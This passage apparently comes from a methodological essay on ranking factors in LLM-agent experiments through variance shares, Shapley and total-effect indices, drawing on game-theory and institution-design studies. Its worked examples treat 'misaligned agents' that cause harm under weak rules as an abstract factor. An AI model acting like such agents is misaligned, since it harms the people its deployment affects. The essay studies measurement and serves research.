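An experimenter who starts from the safe corner, with aligned agents and strong rules, finds that changing either one alone has no effect, while an experimenter who starts from the harmful corner finds that fixing either one removes all the harm. The other two baselines give opposite rankings of the two factors. All four experimenters study the same agents and rules, and all report their results correctly.

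The safe corner is the most misleading baseline, because an experimenter who starts there could conclude that the system withstands both problems. It is also a natural baseline for anyone who takes a working system and introduces one fault at a time. With two factors at two levels, this approach leaves out only one of the four cells, but here that cell is the only harmful one.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad's climate games are a real example of this pattern. Qwen-32B almost never reached the tragedy of the commons unless it had no persona and could see the payoffs. An experimenter who started with a persona and hidden payoffs would see almost no change if she only removed the persona or only revealed the payoffs, but if she started with no persona and visible payoffs, she could eliminate nearly all the tragedies by adding a persona or hiding the payoffs.

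If the experiment is meant to inform a decision about an existing system, that system is the obvious baseline. If there is no such system, the experimenter should run all four combinations of the two factors, or at least repeat the single changes starting with both factors at their other settings.

### How common each condition is

Variance shares have no baseline, because they average over all the cells. They depend instead on how often each condition occurs. Let p be the fraction of agents that are misaligned and q the fraction of deployments with weak rules, and suppose the two are independent. Score harm as 1 and its absence as 0. Misaligned agents then cause harm at an average rate of q, and aligned agents never do, so the variances are

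- objectives: q²·p(1 − p)
- rules: p²·q(1 − q)
- interaction: p(1 − p)·q(1 − q)

They add up to pq(1 − pq), the total variance. If half of deployments have weak rules, the shares are:

| Misaligned agents | Objectives | Rules | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% | 81.8% | 9.1% |

The rarer of the two conditions accounts for the larger share of the variance. When 10% of agents are misaligned, misalignment is rarer than weak rules, and objectives account for nine times as much variance as rules do. When 90% are misaligned, weak rules are rarer, and rules account for more of the variance. Almost every agent would then do harm if it had the chance, so whether a deployment is harmful depends mostly on whether its rules are weak.

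This explains how some of Lewontin's inborn errors of metabolism can be highly heritable but treatable through diet. Few people have the genotype, but nearly everyone eats the food that makes it harmful.

The shares are therefore a poor guide to the choice of remedy. With 10% of agents misaligned and half the rules weak, harm occurs in 5% of deployments. Aligning every agent or strengthening every weak rule would eliminate the harm, and halving the frequency of either condition would reduce it to 2.5%. Improving objectives prevents more harm only if we compare equal changes in percentage points. One point fewer misaligned agents prevents 0.5 points of harm, while one point fewer weak rules prevents 0.1. Which comparison is relevant depends on the resources each change requires.

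### What the experiment holds fixed

An experiment can't rank a factor that it holds at one level, because that factor's variance share is always zero. In *Artificial Institutions*, four buyers and four sellers trade under five sets of rules. The buyers' private values for the good, the sellers' private costs and the instructions about payoffs stay the same under all five. The outcome is efficiency, the percentage of the possible gains from trade that the agents achieve. Efficiency averaged 88.6% in a call market, where software collects sealed offers and matches them, and 56.4% when random pairs had to bargain.

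To test whether rules matter more than aims, the experiment would also have needed agents with different aims, such as sellers who want to drive out their competitors. The software would have blocked some tactics such agents might try, because it raised any asking price below a seller's cost to that cost.

The experiment did cross the rules with four models, so it allows a comparison between rules and model identity. The efficiency in each cell, in percent, was:

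| Model | Call market | Posted offers | Posted bids | Continuous double auction | Bilateral bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 92.3 | 68.2 | 68.0 | 80.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 74.8 | 85.8 | 89.1 | 57.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 63.8 | 54.8 | 51.1 | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| Gemini | 100.0 | 68.2 | 59.8 | 35.2 | 81.0 |

The paper reports no variance shares, but giving the cells equal weight attributes 32% of the variance to the rules, 22% to the model and 46% to their interaction. With so much interaction, a ranking of the two factors from a single baseline is unreliable. Starting from GPT-5 mini in the call market, changing the rules can lower efficiency by up to 37.9 points, and changing the model can lower it by up to 28.5. With the same model in the continuous double auction, where traders arrive one at a time and can accept or post offers, the largest change is 26.0 points for the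 rules and 45.2 for the model. When each of the 20 cells is used as the baseline, the rules have the larger effect in 14 cases and the model in 6. The rules have a slight advantage in this count because there are five sets of rules and only four models.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) held the incentives fixed and changed the agents. The study placed 625 agents on a grid, where each played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. Nine models, run with the same payoffs and grid, produced very different levels of cooperation. The paper concludes that the choice of model is a substantive assumption in a simulation, not a technical detail.

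The experimenters then chose the model whose cooperation was closest to that of people in an earlier experiment, and used it to compare two networks. The agents cooperated 29.1% of the time on the grid and 31.4% on an irregular network, where they had between 2 and 16 neighbours. When the experimenters rewired the connections every round, the rates were 23.8% and 36.1%, so the gap grew from 2.3 points to 12.3. The small gap in the first comparison therefore doesn't show that structure is unimportant. The main comparison of networks also uses only one of the nine models, and the payoffs never change. This design is suited to testing whether language models can stand in for people, but it can't show whether objectives or game structure matter more.

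*Artificial Institutions* and Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues each find that the factor they varied matters. Their results can't be compared to rank the two factors, because one study measures efficiency in a market and the other measures cooperation on a network. A ranking would take an experiment that varies both factors and measures their effects on the same outcome.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

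Even when an experiment varies both factors, the percentage it reports for each depends on what the analyst includes in the denominator. In *Dynamic Governance*, one language model plays a visitor to a financial services website and another plays the site's chatbot, which tries to persuade the visitor to contact an adviser. The governing policy chooses among four persuasion strategies. The friction model determines how the visitor's resistance changes when the strategy suits it well or badly. The paper divides the "between-factor" variance between these two factors, 97% to 3%.

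The paper describes eight friction models but doesn't list the policies included in its analysis of variance. It reports task completion rates of 77 to 80% for three versions of the governed system, 80.3% for a final version, and 59.5% for an ungoverned control. It also reports using this measure to compare the governed versions with the control across all the simulations, which suggests that the control was one of those policies.

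If so, the control may account for most of the 97%. Suppose the analysis gave these five policies equal weight and the first three scored 77, 78.5 and 80%. The variance between policies would be about 62 squared percentage points, and a 3% share for friction would imply a variance of about 1.9. Removing the control would cut the variance between policies to about 1.7. If the friction variance stayed the same, policy's share would drop to roughly half. The 97% would then mostly reflect the difference between some governance and none, and would be little help in choosing a governing policy. If the analysis excluded the control, the 97% reflects differences of about three points between policies, which are large only relative to the even smaller differences between friction models.

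The paper doesn't publish the analysis of variance table or any figures for the residual or the interaction between policy and friction, so readers can't add those terms back to the denominator. The omission is easy to overlook because the introduction states without the qualifier that policy accounts for 97% of outcome variance. If the paper had given the variance of every term in squared percentage points, readers could have calculated the share relevant to their own question.

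The analysis also leaves out the six visitor personas, although the simulations varied them. Their effects must have gone into the residual or disappeared when the analysts averaged over visitors. The personas are the closest thing in this experiment to a difference in the visitors' objectives, and they made an enormous difference to how often visitors contacted an adviser:

| Persona | Control (%) | Final governed version (%) |
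|---|---|---|
| Digital native | 0.6 | 69.3 |
| Fee hawk | 1.0 | 63.8 |
| Three personas already open to contact | Above 90 | 0.1 to 3.9 points higher |
| Grieving proxy | 90.1 | 65.6 |

With equal weights, persona accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variance among these 12 rates, and policy for less than a tenth. The rest is interaction, because governance helped some visitors a great deal but made the bereaved one less likely to contact an adviser. The paper's traffic weights would raise policy's share to at most about a fifth. These shares cover only two policies and may use a different outcome from the published analysis, so they don't replace the 97%, but they show how much the ranking depends on leaving the visitors out.

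The governed system also restricts what the visitor can report. The visitor rates its own resistance from 1 to 5, and when the system detects a falling trend, the software doesn't allow a rating above the previous one. The stricter of the paper's two success measures requires the visitor to finish with low resistance, so some of the effect credited to better persuasion may come from limiting the visitor's answers.

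The 97% does support a narrower conclusion, that the advantage of governance probably doesn't depend on one particular assumption about friction. Averaged over these simulated visitors, changing the policy made much more difference than changing the friction model. But the paper also concludes that the quality of the policy matters more than the sophistication of the individual agents, and it doesn't report varying their sophistication.

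### An early ranking of games and contexts

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, compared the effect of the game with the effect of how the prompt presents it. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 on four games in five social contexts, with 300 runs of each combination. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt, snowdrift (also called chicken) and the prisoner's delight, in which cooperating is always best for the player. The contexts included a summit between heads of state, a meeting between chief executives and a chat between friends.

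Lorè and Heydari ranked the games and contexts with dominance analysis, which fits a regression with every possible subset of the predictors and averages how much each predictor improves the fit. Each game and each context was a separate predictor, so they averaged the scores within each group. Context had the higher average for GPT-3.5, while game had the higher average for GPT-4 and, by a smaller margin, for LLaMa-2. The table gives these averages alongside the totals for each group, calculated from the published scores.

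| Model | Game, average | Context, average | Game, total | Context, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4 | 0.158 | 0.049 | 0.631 | 0.246 |
| LLaMa-2 | 0.056 | 0.046 | 0.225 | 0.232 |

For LLaMa-2, context has the higher total although game has the higher average, because there are five contexts and only four games. The totals seem better suited to comparing whole factors, since the scores in a dominance analysis add up to the fit of the full regression. By that measure, the two factors are nearly tied for LLaMa-2. Context leads for GPT-3.5 but explains very little, since game and context together score only 0.051 for that model, compared with 0.877 for GPT-4. GPT-3.5 mostly defected regardless of the prompt.

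Whether game or context ranks higher for GPT-4 depends on which contexts Lorè and Heydari included. GPT-4 always cooperated between friends, but in the other contexts it broadly cooperated in the stag hunt and the prisoner's delight and defected in the other two games. It therefore defected only when the game encouraged defection and the context was not friendship, much as harm required two conditions in the earlier example. If we treat this pattern as exact, game accounts for 67% of the variance and context for 17%. If four of the five contexts had been friendly instead of one, game would account for 11% and context for 44%, even with GPT-4 responding to each in the same way.

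Later work found that framing can have very large effects, but that these depend on other details of the prompt. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) criticised the earlier study for using only five fixed contexts and for showing models the payoffs, which signals that the task is a game. They had a language model write stories around a single prisoner's dilemma, varying the topic, the characters' relationship and whether the world was real or imaginary. On average, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time in both real and imaginary worlds. Yet in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, cooperation was 98% in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Other combinations must have shifted in the opposite direction for the averages to match.

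Robinson and Burden used the same payoff table throughout, so they can't say whether framing matters more than incentives. Their stories also describe the consequences in words, without stating the payoffs, so a model may have inferred different incentives from different stories. Some of the apparent effect of framing could therefore come from these differences in perceived incentives.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad varied the incentives as well as the framing. Without personas, showing Qwen-32B the payoffs made it far more likely to reach equilibrium in the scenarios that favoured the tragedy of the commons. But in the scenarios that favoured a coordinated move to clean production, the same change lowered its equilibrium rate from 96.1% to 16.6%. An agent that followed the payoffs should have done well in both, so a large effect from showing the payoffs doesn't establish that the model is responding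 to the incentives.

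## Handling interactions between objectives and game structure

For Qwen-32B, visible payoffs raised the equilibrium rate in one kind of scenario and lowered it in the other. Averaging over both kinds would make the payoffs look less important than they are, because the opposite effects partly cancel. If such effects cancel completely, a factor has a main effect of zero even though the outcome depends on it.

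### Effects that cross

Let d now stand for how readily agents cooperate with each other, from 0 for pure competitors to 1 for pure cooperators. Let t describe the game, from 0 for a market where cooperation means fixing prices to 1 for a fishery where it preserves the stock. Suppose the benefit to the public is

Y = (2d − 1)(2t − 1).

The benefit is 1 when cooperators share a fishery or competitors sell in a market, and −1 when cooperators sell in a market or competitors share a fishery.

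Suppose an experimenter samples d and t independently and evenly from 0 to 1. Since 2t − 1 averages zero, the average benefit is zero at every value of d and, by the same reasoning, at every value of t. Both main effects are therefore zero, and the interaction accounts for all of the variance. Someone who read only the main effects would conclude that neither objectives nor the game mattered, although together they determine the benefit exactly.

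Now suppose she studies only fisheries and similar games, with t from 0.75 to 1. Then 2t − 1 runs from 0.5 to 1, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.5²/12, or 0.0208. The range of d stays the same, so 2d − 1 still has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3. The variances are

- objectives: 0.75² × 1/3 = 0.1875
- structure: 0² × 0.0208 = 0
- interaction: 1/3 × 0.0208 = 0.0069

Objectives now account for 96.4% of the variance. If she restricts d instead and samples every kind of game, structure gets the 96.4%.

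| Range of d | Range of t | Objectives (%) | Structure (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 96.4 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 96.4 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 1.8 |

Every row uses the same function. In the second row, the experimenter has only removed the games with t below 0.75, which include all the games where cooperation does harm. Objectives' share of the variance rises from 0 to 96.4%, even though their range is unchanged.

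### Why a small interaction doesn't establish additivity

In the last row the interaction is only 1.8%, and an additive formula fits well:

Y ≈ 0.75(2d − 1) + 0.75(2t − 1) − 0.5625.

Within the sampled ranges, this is never wrong by more than 0.0625. But for pure competitors in a market, where d and t are both 0, it predicts a benefit of −2.06. The true benefit is 1, and no combination of agents and games can produce a benefit below −1.

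The interaction looks small because it shrinks faster than the main effects when the ranges narrow. Halving both ranges around the same midpoints cuts the variance of each main effect to a quarter and the variance of the interaction to a sixteenth. Most smooth response surfaces behave this way, which is why Lewontin did not accept a small interaction over a restricted range as evidence of additivity. Qian and Mahdi similarly warn that the results of local sensitivity analysis carry over to distant settings if the model is linear, but may mislead if it isn't.

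Replicate noise makes the problem worse, because a test could easily miss an interaction that accounts for 1.8% of the variance between cells. An analyst might then drop the interaction from the model as "not significant". Running a single cell at d = t = 0 would have revealed the mistake.

### Ways to assign the interaction

Suppose again that agents cause harm only if they are misaligned and the rules are weak, with 10% of agents misaligned and half of the rules weak. Of the total variance of 0.0475, objectives account for 0.0225, rules for 0.0025 and their interaction for 0.0225. To measure how much objectives matter, an analyst has to decide how to count the interaction.

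The simplest option is to report it separately, which gives 47.4% for objectives, 5.3% for rules and 47.4% for the interaction.

Another option is to count the interaction in full for every factor involved. This gives the total-effect Sobol' index,

S_T = E[Var(Y | all other factors)] / Var(Y).

To calculate the total-effect index for rules, we hold objectives fixed and measure the remaining variance. It is 0 for aligned agents, which never do harm, and 0.25 for misaligned agents, which do harm half the time. Since 10% of agents are misaligned, the average is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. Dividing by the total variance of 0.0475 gives 52.6%, which equals the main effect of rules plus the interaction. The index for objectives is 94.7%. The two indices add up to 147.4% because both include the interaction.

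Shapley effects split each interaction equally among the factors involved. They come from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing what a group of players earns together. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, credit Art Owen with applying it to variance. For independent factors, the Shapley effect of factor i is

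Sh_i = Σ S_u / |u|,

where the sum covers every group u of factors that includes i. S_u is the share of the interaction within that group, or the main-effect share if i is alone, and |u| is the number of factors in the group. An equivalent method is to imagine learning the factors one at a time, and to average what each factor adds over all possible orders. Objectives explain 47.4% of the variance if we learn them first, and another 94.7% if we already know the rules, so their Shapley effect is 71.1%.

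| Convention | Objectives (%) | Rules (%) | Interaction (%) | Sum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate terms | 47.4 | 5.3 | 47.4 | 100 |
| Total effects | 94.7 | 52.6 | counted twice | 147.4 |
| Shapley effects | 71.1 | 28.9 | split equally | 100 |

*A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) points out that, when factors are independent, main effects add up to at most the total variance, total effects to at least the total variance, and Shapley effects to exactly the total variance.

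Objectives rank above rules under all three conventions. With two independent factors, the ranking is always the same because each convention adds the same amount of interaction variance to both. But objectives have 9 times the share of rules in main effects, 2.5 times in Shapley effects and 1.8 times in total effects.

With three or more factors, the ranking of the factors can also depend on which index is used. Iooss and Prieur use the function Y = X1 + X2X3. Suppose the factors are independent with means of zero, X1 contributes 40% of the variance, and the product contributes 60%. X1 has the largest main effect, because X2 and X3 have main effects of zero. It also has the largest Shapley effect, at 40% compared with 30% each for X2 and X3. But it has the smallest total effect, at 40% compared with 60% each for X2 and X3.

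If X1 describes the agents' objectives, and X2 and X3 are two rules of the game, none of these lists directly compares objectives with structure. The share for structure as a whole is Var(E[Y | X2, X3]) / Var(Y), which is 60%. This includes the interaction between the two rules, so it differs from the sum of their main effects, which is zero.

### What each convention is good for

Main effects show which single factor to learn or fix in order to reduce the variance most on average. Someone deciding which factors to ignore needs total effects instead. As Hart and Gremaud explain, a factor's total effect is the relative squared error of the best prediction that leaves the factor out. In the crossing example with the full ranges, objectives have a main effect of 0% but a total effect of 100%, so an experimenter who dropped them because their main effect is zero would lose all ability to predict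 the outcome. A total effect near zero justifies ignoring a factor only within the sampled ranges.

Shapley effects suit someone who needs one number per factor and a list that adds up to 100%. Iooss and Prieur note that a Shapley effect near zero also identifies a factor that can be fixed. They add that Shapley effects don't precisely identify the best factor to learn about first, because they mix main effects with interactions. In the crossing example, objectives and structure each get a Shapley effect of 50%. Two factors with equal effects and no interaction would also get 50% each, but a designer would need different advice.

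Reporting the main effects and the interaction as separate terms is the best default for a published experiment. Readers can calculate total effects and Shapley effects from these terms, but they can't recover the interaction from Shapley effects alone.

### Unbalanced designs

These calculations assume the factors are independent. A factorial design can lose this independence if some runs crash, or if the analyst weights the cells by how often each combination occurs in deployments. In the worked example from the first section, the cooperation rates were 90 and 70 for aligned agents under strong and weak rules, and 60 and 20 for misaligned agents. Suppose 40% of runs pair aligned agents with strong rules, 40% pair misaligned agents with weak rules, and the other two cells have 10% each.

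Averaged over runs, aligned agents cooperate at a rate of 86 and misaligned agents at 28. Part of this 58-point gap exists because most of the aligned agents also had strong rules. Statistical software can handle this overlap with different types of sums of squares. Type I assigns the overlap to whichever factor the analyst enters first. Type II assigns each factor only the variation it adds to a model that contains the other factor's main effect. Type III assigns each factor only the variation it adds to a model that contains both the other factor's main effect and the interaction.

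| Method | Objectives (%) | Rules (%) | Interaction (%) | Assigned to neither (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I, objectives first | 84.0 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Type I, rules first | 25.6 | 72.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Type II or III | 25.6 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 58.4 |

Types II and III agree because this example is symmetrical, but in general they differ. All the methods agree when every cell has the same number of runs.

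Type I is reasonable if something justifies the order, for example if the agents' objectives influenced which rules people gave them. Type II has the clearest meaning when the interaction is negligible. Type III compares averages that weight every cell equally, so it suits an experiment whose cell sizes are unequal by accident. In a simulation, the experimenter can usually avoid the problem by running the missing games.

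She shouldn't remove the imbalance if it reflects how people deploy agents. But if she keeps it, the variance no longer has a unique decomposition, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains. Shapley effects still add up to 100%, and in this example they are 55.6% for objectives and 44.4% for rules, but they can't distinguish an interaction from a correlation between the factors. Iooss and Prieur show that if the outcome depends on only one factor, a second factor that has a correlation of ρ with the first gets a Shapley effect of ρ²/2. The correlation in this example is 0.6, so rules that had no effect on the outcome would still get 18%.

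### Whether the shares are meaningless

Because so many conventions are available, the shares are meaningless for some questions, though they can still answer others.

Suppose a misaligned agent under weak rules causes harm, and either aligning the agent or strengthening the rules would have prevented all of it. If we credit each factor with the harm its removal would have prevented, the shares add up to 200%. Splitting the credit equally would give the same answer for any pair of jointly necessary conditions, whatever the agent or the rules were like. There is no further fact about how much of the harm came from each factor, just as there is none about how much of Lewontin's wall came from the mortar and how much from the bricks.

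By contrast, once the experimenter has chosen the ranges and weights, and if the factors are independent, variance divides into main effects and an interaction in only one way. The 47.4% for objectives in the harm example means that learning whether the agent is aligned reduces the variance from 0.0475 to 0.025 on average. The total effect of 52.6% for rules means that predicting harm from objectives alone leaves 52.6% of the variance unexplained. New runs with the same ranges and weights could show either figure to be wrong.

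Only dividing the interaction between objectives and rules requires a further convention. An equal split gives objectives 71.1% of the variance in total, while a split in proportion to the main effects gives them 90%, and no experiment could show which is correct. The question of how much of the interaction really belongs to objectives can therefore fairly be called meaningless. The main effects, the total effects and the interaction itself are meaningful because they are facts about the sampled population. Shapley effects also have a definite meaning, as averages over the orders in which the factors could be learned, but few decisions depend on that average.

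### The payoff-scaling study

Han and colleagues found large interactions in a complete factorial design, which makes their prisoner's dilemma study a useful test of these distinctions. In each game, two copies of the same model play ten rounds as suspects under interrogation, and both are prompted to minimise their penalties. In the original version, each player gets a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets 10. The payoff scale multiplies all these penalties.

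The experimenters used existing prompt templates in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, and neither agent knew the other's persona. They also ran a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on the same grid. They left it out of the main results, which cover five models, because its provider labels it a preview, so other researchers might not be able to rerun the same version.

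| Term | Five models (%) | Six models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 45.4 | 44.8 |
| Language | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Payoff scale | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Model × language | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| Model × scale | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| Language × scale | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Residual | 8.7 | 9.5 |

The analysis uses type II sums of squares, but the grid is balanced, so the other types would give the same shares.

In both columns, the interaction between model and scale is at least three times as large as the main effect of scale. The models respond to scale differently, so averaging over them cancels much of the response. As the penalties grew, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate rose from 43.8% at the smallest scale to 65.3% at the largest, while Qwen3's fell slightly. For six of the ten pairs of models, the curves of cooperation against scale are negatively correlated. On average, a model's cooperation rate varied by 24.9 percentage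 points across the scales, but the rate for all five models together varied by only 15.4.

Much of the remaining main effect of payoff scale comes from Grok. Without Grok, payoff scale explains 0.9% of the variance, which is not statistically significant (F = 1.15 with 9 and 108 degrees of freedom, p = 0.33). The average cooperation rate of the other four models stays between about 53 and 59% at every scale, although GPT-5.4 Nano's own rate moves by 24 points and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's by 19.

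In a separate test on individual games, Han and colleagues still find a significant association with scale after removing Grok. The two results are compatible because the analysis of variance compares the shared effect of scale with the residual, which consists mainly of the three-way interaction, whereas the test on individual games compares that effect with the variation between games. So the four-model average changes by more than chance would explain, but not by more than we would expect from four models that each respond irregularly in five languages.

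The effect of scale also varies with the language of the prompt. From the smallest scale to the largest, Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rose from 35% to 46% in English but fell from 65% to 40% in French. Language itself may not cause these differences. The Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the outcomes as penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward, so the experimenters treat the five versions as five different prompts.

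### Reversals in the effect of persona

The effect of the persona line also depends on scale. The next table gives the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. At the two lowest scales, no penalty in the prompt is greater than 1.

| Model | Two lowest scales | Eight higher scales |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
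| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

Claude and Gemini behave like the crossing function. For Gemini, even the sign of the cooperative persona's main effect depends on the mix of scales the experimenters chose. Averaged over all ten scales, the persona raises cooperation by 8.8 points. If half the scales had been low instead of a fifth, and the persona's effects at low and higher scales had stayed the same, it would have lowered cooperation by 11.6 points.

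Han and colleagues don't know why the reversal happens. Models may read small decimals differently from whole numbers, but a small test on Gemini suggests that formatting alone isn't the explanation, since printing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two changed cooperation by only about 1 point. Qwen and Grok cooperated less under the cooperative persona at every scale. Han and colleagues suggest that this is because the story is ambiguous, as a cooperative suspect might help his partner or the police. If so, the persona line did change what these models pursued, but not in the direction the experimenters intended.

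### Does model individuality dominate the game?

Han and colleagues say their decomposition confirms that "model individuality dominates the game". Of the three factors in the decomposition, model identity does rank first under every convention. The next table treats the whole residual as a three-way interaction, which slightly overstates the Shapley and total effects because the residual also contains noise.

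| Factor | Main effect (%) | Shapley effect (%) | Total effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 45.4 | 65.8 | 89.0 |
| Payoff scale | 5.8 | 19.5 | 36.1 |
| Language | 1.5 | 14.7 | 30.9 |

Payoff scale has a main effect of 5.8%, but its total effect is six times as large. Someone who predicted cooperation from the model and the language alone would therefore miss over a third of the variance between cells.

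The decomposition also averages over personas. The published persona effects allow persona to be added back, using the 100 combinations of model, payoff scale and the agent's own persona, averaged over languages and partners. Without persona, the model accounts for 66% of the variance between these averages. With persona included, the model accounts for 28%, persona for 11%, and their interaction for 37%, the largest term. Model identity still has the largest total effect, at 79% compared with 58% for persona. But the same instruction can have opposite effects on different models, so the result no longer suggests that a model has a fixed level of cooperation that an instruction merely adjusts.

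A more basic problem is that changing the payoff scale doesn't change the game's strategic structure. An agent that cared only about the penalties would have behaved the same way at every scale, so payoff scale would have explained none of the variance even if the agent responded perfectly to incentives. Different incentives could still have a large effect, as they did in the study of similarity scores.

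Other evidence in the paper gives the phrase some support. In all five models, an agent's choice depended more on its own previous move than on its partner's, although the difference was small for Claude. This suggests that the other player's behaviour, an important part of the game, had limited influence on the agents. But this evidence comes from play within one game, and the agents might have responded strongly to a change in the payoffs.

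The results therefore show that these five models cooperated at very different rates and responded differently to the same changes in scale, language and persona. To find out whether such differences matter more than the game, the experimenters would have to run each model in games with different incentives. At the list prices Han and colleagues report, rerunning all 10,000 games with a different payoff structure would cost only about $123.

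## Testing a ranking and stating what it shows

An experimenter has to run new games to learn about incentives nobody has tried. But she can test a ranking in several ways with very little extra work, using the results she already has.

Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, published a table that suits this purpose. They organised teams of language-model agents after seven historical institutions, and also ran a single agent with no institution around it. In the Qin-Han, Soviet and Mongol designs, agents pass work along a chain. The Tang design adds a reviewer who can send a plan back for revision, while the US federal design has five reviewers who can reject it outright. The Edo design splits work among parallel groups, and the Athenian one puts proposals to a vote. Each design ran on three models and attempted the 23 short tasks of a benchmark called PinchBench.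 The average scores, in percent, were:

| Design | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Qin-Han | 79.5 | 30.2 | 65.3 |
| Soviet | 61.6 | 8.7 | 63.4 |
| Mongol | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Tang | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| US federal | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |
| Edo | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| Athenian | 68.4 | 12.9 | 57.9 |

The gap between the best and worst design is 57.1 points for MiniMax, 58.6 for Kimi and 60.5 for Gemini. MiniMax's worst design is the single agent, and its gap between actual institutions is 45.2 points. Fei and colleagues conclude that designers should treat the choice of architecture as "on par with model capability". The outcome here is task success, so the models differ in skill at least as much as in what they pursue, but the tests work the same way for any two factors.

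### Leaving out one level at a time

The simplest test is to recalculate the variance shares several times, leaving out a different level each time. The paper doesn't report variance shares. Those below give every remaining cell equal weight, and the interaction share includes any noise.

| Cells included | Model (%) | Design (%) | Interaction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 50.9 | 12.4 | 36.7 |
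| Without MiniMax | 50.3 | 16.8 | 32.9 |
| Without Gemini | 55.7 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| Without Kimi | 3.3 | 47.3 | 49.3 |
| Without any one design | 46 to 65 | 10 to 15 | 24 to 41 |

The model accounts for a larger share of the variance than the design in ten of the eleven reduced tables. The exception is the table that leaves out Kimi. Kimi averaged 23.5%, while the other two models averaged 64.4% and 57.8%. So the claim that the model matters more than the design depends on including one weak model, much as the effect of payoff scale in Han and colleagues' study depended mostly on Grok.

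The experimenter can keep Kimi in, since people do use weak models, but she should report that the ranking depends on including it. This test needs a factor with at least three levels, because removing one of only two leaves the factor with no variance.

### Reweighting the runs

Removing a level sets its weight to zero, but the experimenter can also try other weights. Suppose MiniMax and Gemini are equally common, all eight designs are equally common, and Kimi's share of deployments varies. The model accounts for more of the variance than the design when Kimi has between about 8.5% and 83% of deployments. The design accounts for more below 8.5%, where the models in use are too similar to account for much, and above 83%, where nearly every team runs on Kimi. A reader who knows roughly how common weak models are can therefore tell which ranking applies to her.

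With many factors, or factors that vary continuously, there are too many possible weightings to try by hand. The method by Hart and Gremaud mentioned earlier searches for the most damaging one automatically. It works on total effects and has four steps:

1. Divide the sampled space into boxes, each containing at least 50 runs, with smaller boxes where the outcome changes more.
2. For each box, calculate whether a little more probability there would raise or lower a factor's total effect.
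3. Add probability to the boxes that raise it and take probability from the boxes that lower it, or do the reverse.
4. Recalculate every total effect by reweighting the existing runs.

The shift has to be limited because heavy reweighting makes the estimates depend on a few runs. One suggestion is to accept a shift only if no factor's standard error, relative to its total effect, grows by more than half. The search is repeated for each factor, and then for each factor's fraction of the sum of all the total effects, which can reveal changes in the ranking that the first search misses. In an example with the formula 1.5X1 + 1.25X2 + X3, the weighting that moved the total effects most lowered all three together and left their relative importance unchanged. A different weighting reduced X1's lead over the others.

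If two factors swap ranks under an accepted weighting, the experimenter can't be certain which matters more. This happened in a test on the Lorenz system, a small set of equations for convection in the atmosphere. The test varied three coefficients by 3% and three starting values by 20%. Two of the coefficients clearly mattered most, but which came first depended on the weighting. One starting value had almost no influence under any weighting tried.

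Hart and Gremaud's *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (2018) changes the weights of each factor separately, so the factors stay independent. This suits a crossed experiment better than the original method, which can introduce correlations that the design removed. In their example, a model predicts the concentration of a contaminant from nine inputs, each varied by ±30%. The strength of the source ranked first with the original weights but fifth with the weights least favourable to it, while three minor inputs stayed minor throughout.

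Other researchers have found similar instability without searching for the worst case. In *Sensitivity analysis of a sensitivity analysis*, Paleari and Confalonieri (2016) repeated the analysis of a rice-growth model with many plausible parameter distributions. The two most influential parameters changed places in 22% of cases, even though the model's behaviour usually changes little. Most of the instability came from parameters with nonlinear effects or interactions with other parameters. In a later study of crop models, *Tailoring parameter distributions to specific germplasm*, one parameter moved from fourth place to first when distributions for particular rice varieties replaced those from the literature.

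Reweighting cannot extend a range, and it can also make results look more stable than they are. In a second version of the Lorenz test, Hart and Gremaud gave one starting value an uneven distribution, and their program never divided the space along that input. The method could then shift the weights only slightly, so the results looked stable. When they divided the space differently, larger changes appeared. An experimenter should therefore report how far the weights moved as well as how much the ranking changed.

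### Changing the ranges

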